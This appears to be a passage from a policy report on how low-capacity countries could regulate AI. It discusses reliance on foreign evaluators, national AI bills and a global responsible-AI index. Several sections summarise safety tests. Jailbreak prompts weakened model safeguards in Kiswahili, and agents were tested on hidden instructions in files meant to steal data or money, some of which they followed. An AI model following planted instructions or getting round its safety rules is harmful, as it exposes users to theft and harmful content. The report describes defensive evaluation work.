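The WHO's collaborative registration procedure shows how countries can rely on an outside evaluator. The WHO assesses a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness and inspects the factory. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO gives its full reports in confidence to the countries where the company wants to sell. Each national regulator confirms that the product on offer is the same one the WHO assessed and considers anything particular to its own country, but does not repeat the clinical trials. It aims to decide within 90 days.

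A country still has to do several jobs itself. It has to check that storage conditions suit its climate, because conditions that work in Geneva may ruin a medicine in Mombasa. It also has to approve a label that patients can read, look for fakes in local pharmacies and collect reports of side effects. The WHO cannot do these jobs from abroad, and they continue for as long as the medicine is on sale.

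This kind of reliance is harder with AI. A tablet has a fixed recipe, so a regulator can tell whether it is the same one that the WHO tested. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and each company that uses it adds its own instructions and data. A regulator would therefore have more trouble telling whether the product is the same, and would have to check again after each significant change.

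### Tests by government AI institutes

AI's closest equivalent to the WHO's assessors is a network of government testing bodies. The American AI standards centre founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined at the start as the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Brazil, India and Nigeria are not members.

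The network has run joint tests that include Kiswahili. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with crimes, tried to extract private information or used jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safety rules. Speakers of each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

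Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Kiswahili, and the two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models also produced more nonsense in Kiswahili, and sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few people judge each language, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

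*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of two AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents received 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The better agent handled 46 percent of the tasks correctly on average, and the other handled 23 percent. Some of the failures were technical, so these figures understate how often the agents tried to behave safely.

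The agent test also measured whether another AI model could replace the human markers, which would help a regulator with few staff. The two AI markers disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the marker and the language, and were usually too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are among the languages with the fewest speakers in rich countries to check the marking.

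Other countries can reuse much of this work. Singapore's institute put the multilingual prompts and scoring methods in its public testing toolkit, Moonshot, so a Tanzanian university could run the Kiswahili prompts on a model released this month. The results are harder to reuse. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model got which score, so a ministry choosing between the two models would not know which to avoid. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024, and developers have released many models since. Medicines regulators avoid both problems by sharing a report that names the exact product under review.

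The network is making evaluations easier to compare. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI institute, describes the network's first shared guidance for outside evaluators, which covers test settings, scoring and records. France's institute recommended that evaluators with little money first decide what result would change a decision, then run a light test before a thorough one. A small regulator could adopt this approach immediately.

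### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators have recently gained closer access to the most advanced models than most governments have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

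No regulator in Nairobi or Brasília is likely to get such access soon, so published reports from these evaluators would be well worth using. They could show whether a model deceives its operators or can carry out cyberattacks, and the findings would apply wherever people use the same version. The companies still decide which evaluators get access, so evaluators, like the auditors in Gujarat, have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Being able to publish without the company's approval makes this problem less serious.

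A regulator that relies on foreign evaluations would also want to see the parts that companies remove from the published versions. Under the WHO's procedure, manufacturers let national regulators read full assessments in confidence. AI companies could do the same for governments that promise secrecy and can keep it. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. Confidential sharing would let other governments judge the evidence without making those details public.

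### What foreign testers cannot answer

Suppose a Kenyan lender builds an assistant on an American company's model. It answers borrowers in Kiswahili and recommends who should get a loan.

| Question | Can a foreign test answer it? | What remains to be done in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help someone write scam messages in English? | Yes, if the test names the model and version | Check that the lender uses that version |
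| Will it do so in Kiswahili? | Partly | Run the public prompts and have fluent speakers mark the answers |
| Does it understand borrowers who mix Kiswahili and English? | Probably not | Test it on real messages with names removed |
| Does it reject women more often than men who repay equally well? | No | Compare the lender's decisions with repayment records |
| May the lender use borrowers' contact lists? | No | Apply Kenyan law |

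The closer a question gets to an actual decision about a borrower, the more the answer depends on local facts. Singapore's institute makes the related point in the network's discussions that evaluators need to test whole systems in realistic conditions as well as the models inside them. The lender's records are in Kenya, and only a Kenyan authority or court can compel the company to produce them.

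Even a careful translation can miss local conditions, and Vij and colleagues say that literal translations are not enough. In the Cantonese test, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to ask for something illegal no longer did. A prompt about lending or land that makes sense in London could fail in the same way in Kisumu.

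Local testing need not be expensive. Testing two models on 156 tasks each would give a Kiswahili speaker 312 records to mark, which is about two weeks' work at 15 minutes per record. The marker would need good judgement and training more than an engineering degree.

### Lower costs against dependence

One reason to rely on others is cost. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the agent exercise and could use the roughly 146 others that its partners supplied. It also gained influence, because the shared test included frauds that Kenyans had described. Jamin Tan of Singapore's media and technology regulator told the IAPP conference that a small nation cannot take a "take it or leave it approach" with global companies, but can shape international practice by building coalitions. Singapore led the multilingual exercise and half of the agent one, but it is rich, and poorer members may find it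 harder to lead.

Critics fear that a country that relies on foreign assessments will never develop its own experts, and that richer partners will choose the questions. This fear has some basis in Kenya, where most AI research funding comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego and refocused on measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Better measurement may be just what Kenya needs, but Kenya is one of ten members, most of them much richer.

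Relying on foreign partners can also leave a country exposed if these arrangements end. The EU can withdraw an adequacy decision, and an evaluator can lose its access to a company. Such a loss would do the most damage to a regulator that had let its own skills decline.

The critics' argument is a better case for limiting reliance on foreign work than for refusing it. A Kenyan authority that tried to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would have no one left to examine lenders, and it would probably test the models less well than Britain's institute does. It makes sense to use foreign work on questions that have the same answer everywhere, and to keep scarce staff for decisions about people in the country. The regulator should say publicly which foreign assessments it used, so that others can object to them.

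The regulator should repeat a small random sample of the foreign tests, as engineering colleges did with audits in Gujarat. If the results differ, it can ask the foreign tester why before relying on the rest. Repeating the tests would also give its staff practice in running evaluations, which they would need if the foreign tester stopped sharing its results.

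## Can these regulators carry out the AI laws now being written?

New AI laws would require much more of regulators than repeating a few foreign tests. Bills in Brazil and Kenya would have officials oversee AI systems according to their risk, check impact assessments and investigate systems already in use. In both countries, the closest thing to an AI regulator today is a data protection office with too few staff for its current work.

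### What AI adds to a regulator's work

Many data protection breaches are visible on paper, but a scoring model's bias against women is not, because each rejection can look reasonable by itself. To find the bias, a regulator needs thousands of decisions to compare, the power to demand them and staff who can analyse them.

The company that developed an AI model is often abroad. A Kenyan bank can explain how it uses a model, but it may know little about how an American company trained it, and a Kenyan official can do little to make that company explain. Lawmakers can instead place the duties on the bank, which can require the developer to provide documents as part of their contract, but a small clinic that subscribes to the same service lacks the bargaining power to do this.

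Models also change after approval, and an impact assessment describes only one version, so it becomes less accurate with every update. Requiring a new assessment after each significant change would multiply the work, and someone would have to decide which changes are significant.

Some developers let anyone download their models, including the two that government institutes tested in Kiswahili. Indonesia could block Grok because it is a service with an owner, but no ministry can block a downloaded model on a fraudster's laptop, and the fraudster can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. Regulators can still pursue the person who misuses the model or the platform that spreads the results, which is closer to ordinary policing than to approving a product.

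### Brazil's bill

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, follows the EU in sorting systems by risk. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans a short list of uses and puts stricter duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or an essential service. Companies would have to assess the impact of these systems, which would close a gap European data protection authorities noticed in current Brazilian law.

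The ANPD would coordinate enforcement and supervise AI in activities that have no regulator, while existing regulators would supervise it in their own industries. The agency would not have to learn banking or medicine, but it would still have a lot to supervise, including most hiring software. It would take on this work while its AI centre is new, most of its staff are temporary or on loan, and the children's safety law is still taking up their time.

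The bill's assessments would be as weak as the one for Paraná's schools unless the agency reads a sample of them and asks for the supporting evidence.

Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote on the bill until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to adapt to the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign, so an existing body with a narrow mandate moved faster than the legislature.

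Smaller bills are also moving through the lower house. In June its science and technology committee approved one that would give consumers human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports that the committee has also backed a bill applying data protection rules to the data AI systems use. The second bill may change little, because the ANPD already relied on data protection law when it stopped Meta's AI training.

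### India's guidelines

India has decided against a general AI law for now. The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) argue that existing laws on technology, data protection, consumers and crime cover most of the harms from AI, and that the government can fill gaps as it finds them. A group of senior officials would coordinate the ministries and regulators, and companies would adopt voluntary safeguards.

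Relying on existing regulators saves the cost of a new one and is reasonable where they work. India's competition commission won changes from WhatsApp, and its central bank supervises lenders. But the guidelines also rely on the data protection law. That law's Board has no members, and the law does not give people a right to have an automated decision reviewed.

The rules on synthetic media are binding. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label images, sound or video that software has generated or altered to look real. Large social networks must ask users to declare such material and use technical tools to check those declarations. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36.

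A platform that breaks these rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, so the government can pressure it without a staff of inspectors. Missing labels are harder to police because officials cannot easily tell whether an unlabelled video needs one, and people running downloaded models can leave the label off. The three-hour limit also encourages platforms to delete first and check later, which is dangerous when the government wants a video removed that embarrasses it.

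### Kenya's proposed AI commissioner

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would create an independent AI Commissioner to sort systems into four levels of risk, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Companies that supply or use high-risk systems would have to assess the dangers and the effects on human rights before launch, keep documentation and make the system's decisions explainable.

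The high-risk level covers systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, which together make up most of the Kenyan economy. An app that forecasts rain for farmers might need the same assessments as one that scores borrowers' creditworthiness, unless the minister narrowed the criteria in regulations. The Commissioner would also audit systems, monitor them after launch, investigate complaints, keep a public register, run regulatory sandboxes and organise AI lessons across the country.

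Kenya's data protection office already misses its targets, and its job is narrower than the one the AI Commissioner would have. The two offices would compete for money and for the few specialists who accept public salaries. The bill allows the new office to take grants and donations, which risks making it dependent on its donors, as Nigeria's commission risks by accepting Meta's support.

Some of the design is good. The Public Service Commission would have to advertise a vacancy within seven days, whereas India's law sets no deadline for filling its Board. The Commissioner could delegate any power to another statutory regulator, so the central bank could check lenders' models and the AI office would not have to hire bankers. The five-year term is a weaker point because it is renewable once, which would give a Commissioner who wanted a second term a reason to please the government.

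The most serious offences, such as launching a high-risk system without an assessment, carry a fine of up to KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. The same maximum fine applies to companies of any size, so it could ruin a start-up but, like the office's data protection fines, would hardly affect a bank. Prison may worry a bank's directors more, since they would also be guilty if they knew of the offence and did not exercise due diligence. But prosecutors would need technical evidence to secure a conviction.

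The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable because much of Kenya's AI industry consists of low-margin start-ups that adapt open-source tools. This is a good argument for lighter duties on small firms, but it does not explain why a large bank should be free to use an untested scoring model.

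*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 4 December 2026) reported the committee's advice that legislation should wait for a national policy, which the government has been working on since November 2025. In August, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) had already pointed out that the country had a strategy, a proposed law and a draft policy at the same time. The strategy alone needs at least KSh 152 billion by 2030, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. Spread over five years, that is about 35 times the data protection office's annual budget, though half of the money is for infrastructure.

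Nigeria has started by adding AI governance to the existing yearly audits that licensed private firms carry out. A Nigerian AI law that relied on the same firms would have the same weaknesses as those audits.

### Plans beyond a country's means

Bangladesh's AI policy shows the clearest mismatch between a plan and the state that has to carry it out. The policy calls for seven new bodies, including an oversight committee with court-like powers, and makes impact assessments mandatory for high-risk systems. It also proposes a national language model, although major government databases cannot exchange data, according to Chowdhury and Das. They expect one of the new bodies to open with a dozen borrowed officials. If all seven did the same, they would have 84 staff in total, and possibly nobody who could test a model.

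Even the EU, whose AI Office has about 140 staff, is struggling to carry out its AI law. According to Chowdhury and Das, only eight of the 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, and the technical standards companies need are also late.

Rwanda has struggled to fund its 2023 AI policy, which would cost an estimated 76.5 million dollars over five years. The country had raised 1.2 million dollars, less than 2 percent of that, according to figures from the policy's first year. The gap may have narrowed since, but the Responsible AI Office that the policy promised had still not opened in April 2026. A shortage of money explains the unbuilt programmes better than it explains the missing office, because a small office would cost a tiny part of the full budget.

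Rwanda still appears more serious about AI than its unopened office suggests. Its policy focuses on specific problems, such as access to healthcare and farm productivity, and internet use in the country rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024. Ghana also promised a Responsible AI Office that does not exist, and its cabinet took more than two years to approve the strategy that called for it.

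### What the Global Index on Responsible AI found

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are in 135 countries. A researcher for each country answered up to 382 questions about its government's activity between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team checked the answers. Government policy makes up 60 percent of a country's score, civil society activity 10 percent, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that gravely threaten rights.

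The policy part covers 17 topics, including children's rights, transparency and redress. Adams and colleagues count a case each time a country has a framework that covers one of these topics. A framework can be anything from a statute to a set of principles.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Topics covered, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
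| Topics covered, 2026 edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Cases where the framework is not binding | 42% | 78% |
| Cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |
| New cases of binding coverage since the first edition | 67 | 9 |

The last row overstates how active developed countries were. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of their 67 gains because it is counted separately for each member state and each topic it covers. Without the Act, developed countries gained 16 and developing countries nine.

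The implementation figures overstate progress everywhere. Training was the most common activity, with courses or workshops in 70 countries, but only 28 countries had an independent oversight body. Brazil's evidence on protecting workers from AI consists of a ministry working group and a public hearing. These may lead to protections, but neither would help a worker dismissed by an algorithm. Regulators that detect and correct breaches are probably much rarer than the 45 percent figure suggests.

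Governments also regulate themselves less than they regulate companies. Only 18 percent of the countries require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, although publishing a list costs very little. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of governments using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks in 35 countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya. They admit that the penalty for such uses may fall harder on open countries than on secretive ones, because journalists and campaigners in open countries can find and report them.

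The index also does not examine companies or individual AI systems, so a high score does not show that the systems in a country are fair. It covers countries where the researchers could find suitable local experts, and it relies on public evidence. Its background conditions include phone prices and low-carbon energy, which have little to do with regulating AI. The data end before India's guidelines and Kenya's bill appeared.

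### One lender under four designs

A government that lacks the staff to enforce a full AI law could rely on voluntary rules until it has more capacity, give people broad rights and let courts develop them, leave AI to existing sector regulators, or build one well-funded regulator for a few sectors. The response to the same faulty AI system would differ greatly under each option.

Suppose a lender gets 200,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and scores them with a model it rents from a foreign company, which updates it every three months. After one update, the lender rejects 30 percent of women and 25 percent of men. The country has a data protection authority of 100 people, two of whom can analyse a model, and a central bank that licenses lenders.

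No borrower could notice this. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 of each, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 samples. Even that gap would not prove that the model was unfair, because the women who apply might earn less on average.

A better test compares the default rates of men and women whom the lender accepted with the same score. If 9 percent of the men default but only 6 percent of the women, the model is treating women as riskier than they are. But the tester has to wait for the loans to fall due, and if they last six months, the developer will have replaced the model at least twice by then. Any test for this fault therefore requires the lender to keep each applicant's score, the version of the model and the outcome of the loan.

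Under voluntary rules, the lender might sign a code and promise to test for bias. *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, a commentary by the consultancy Vellum, favours a flexible approach because AI scoring is already widening access to credit and lowering risk. Laws passed before anyone knows which duties matter can also lock in the wrong ones. The lender also has a commercial reason to correct the fault, since it loses the interest it would have earned from each reliable borrower it turns away.

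But a lender that never tests will not discover what it is losing, and nobody will check. Careful lenders are also the most likely to sign a voluntary code. The larger problem is that governments that wait for regulators to build capacity rarely set a date for binding rules. When Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, the ICT minister promised an AI bill within four months, Citizen Digital reported. The bill that the Senate committee rejected 19 months later came from a senator, not the minister. A government that chooses voluntary rules could avoid this delay by announcing at the start when the code will become a condition of holding a licence.

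Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets them object to such decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Adams and colleagues cite both as exceptions to the weak rules common in developing countries. Rights like these cost the state little, apply to public bodies as well as companies, and do not go out of date when the technology changes. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, argues that institutions must answer for decisions in lending and hiring, which would stop a lender from blaming the foreign developer.

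A woman who asked for a review might get her loan within weeks, once an employee had looked at her income, but the model would go on rejecting other women. To challenge the model, an association would have to persuade a judge to order disclosure of thousands of records and appoint an expert to examine them. Kenyan judges have acted quickly when a ministry's impact assessment was missing, but this dispute would depend on statistics. Lenders would not know what standard to meet until the first judgment. Chowdhury and Das add that the people most exposed to unregulated AI, such as rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to invoke their protections.

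**Existing sector regulators.** The central bank could make it a condition of every lending licence that the lender keep the records and run the comparison of defaults twice a year. It already knows who the lenders are, receives reports from them and can refuse them a licence. The threat of refusal probably helped against Kenya's abusive loan apps. The foreign developer matters less here because the lender must get what it needs from the developer or change supplier.

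Central bankers may not care enough about the fault, because their main job is to keep lenders solvent and a model that rejects too many good borrowers does not threaten solvency. They would also miss apps that operate without a licence. The two analysts at the data protection authority could help by writing the test and repeating it at a few lenders. Brazil's bill divides the work in roughly this way.

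Chowdhury and Das want a single well-funded regulator with real authority that concentrates on two or three sectors. They also want trained civil servants and government databases that can exchange data. If credit were one of the sectors and 40 lenders held most of the market, two specialists could test each lender in three weeks. Testing all 40 every year would take 240 person-weeks, or between five and six full-time staff. The same regulator could not do this for every hospital, school, farm and employer on the Kenyan bill's high-risk list.

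This design would catch the fault most reliably if the money arrived, but Rwanda's figures suggest it may not. People harmed in sectors the regulator had not chosen would have to rely on existing law. With everything concentrated in one body, a government could also end supervision by weakening that one office, as India has done by leaving its Board empty.

The comparison would come out differently for hiring software. Most countries do not license employers, so no licensing authority like the central bank can impose conditions on them, though a labour inspectorate might take its place. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software was involved, and employers seldom record how well the people they rejected would have done, which makes the fairness test harder. Uruguay's 2025 law on platform work gives workers a written explanation of automated decisions about their conditions, including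 dismissal, but it covers only people who already work through a platform, not applicants rejected by software.
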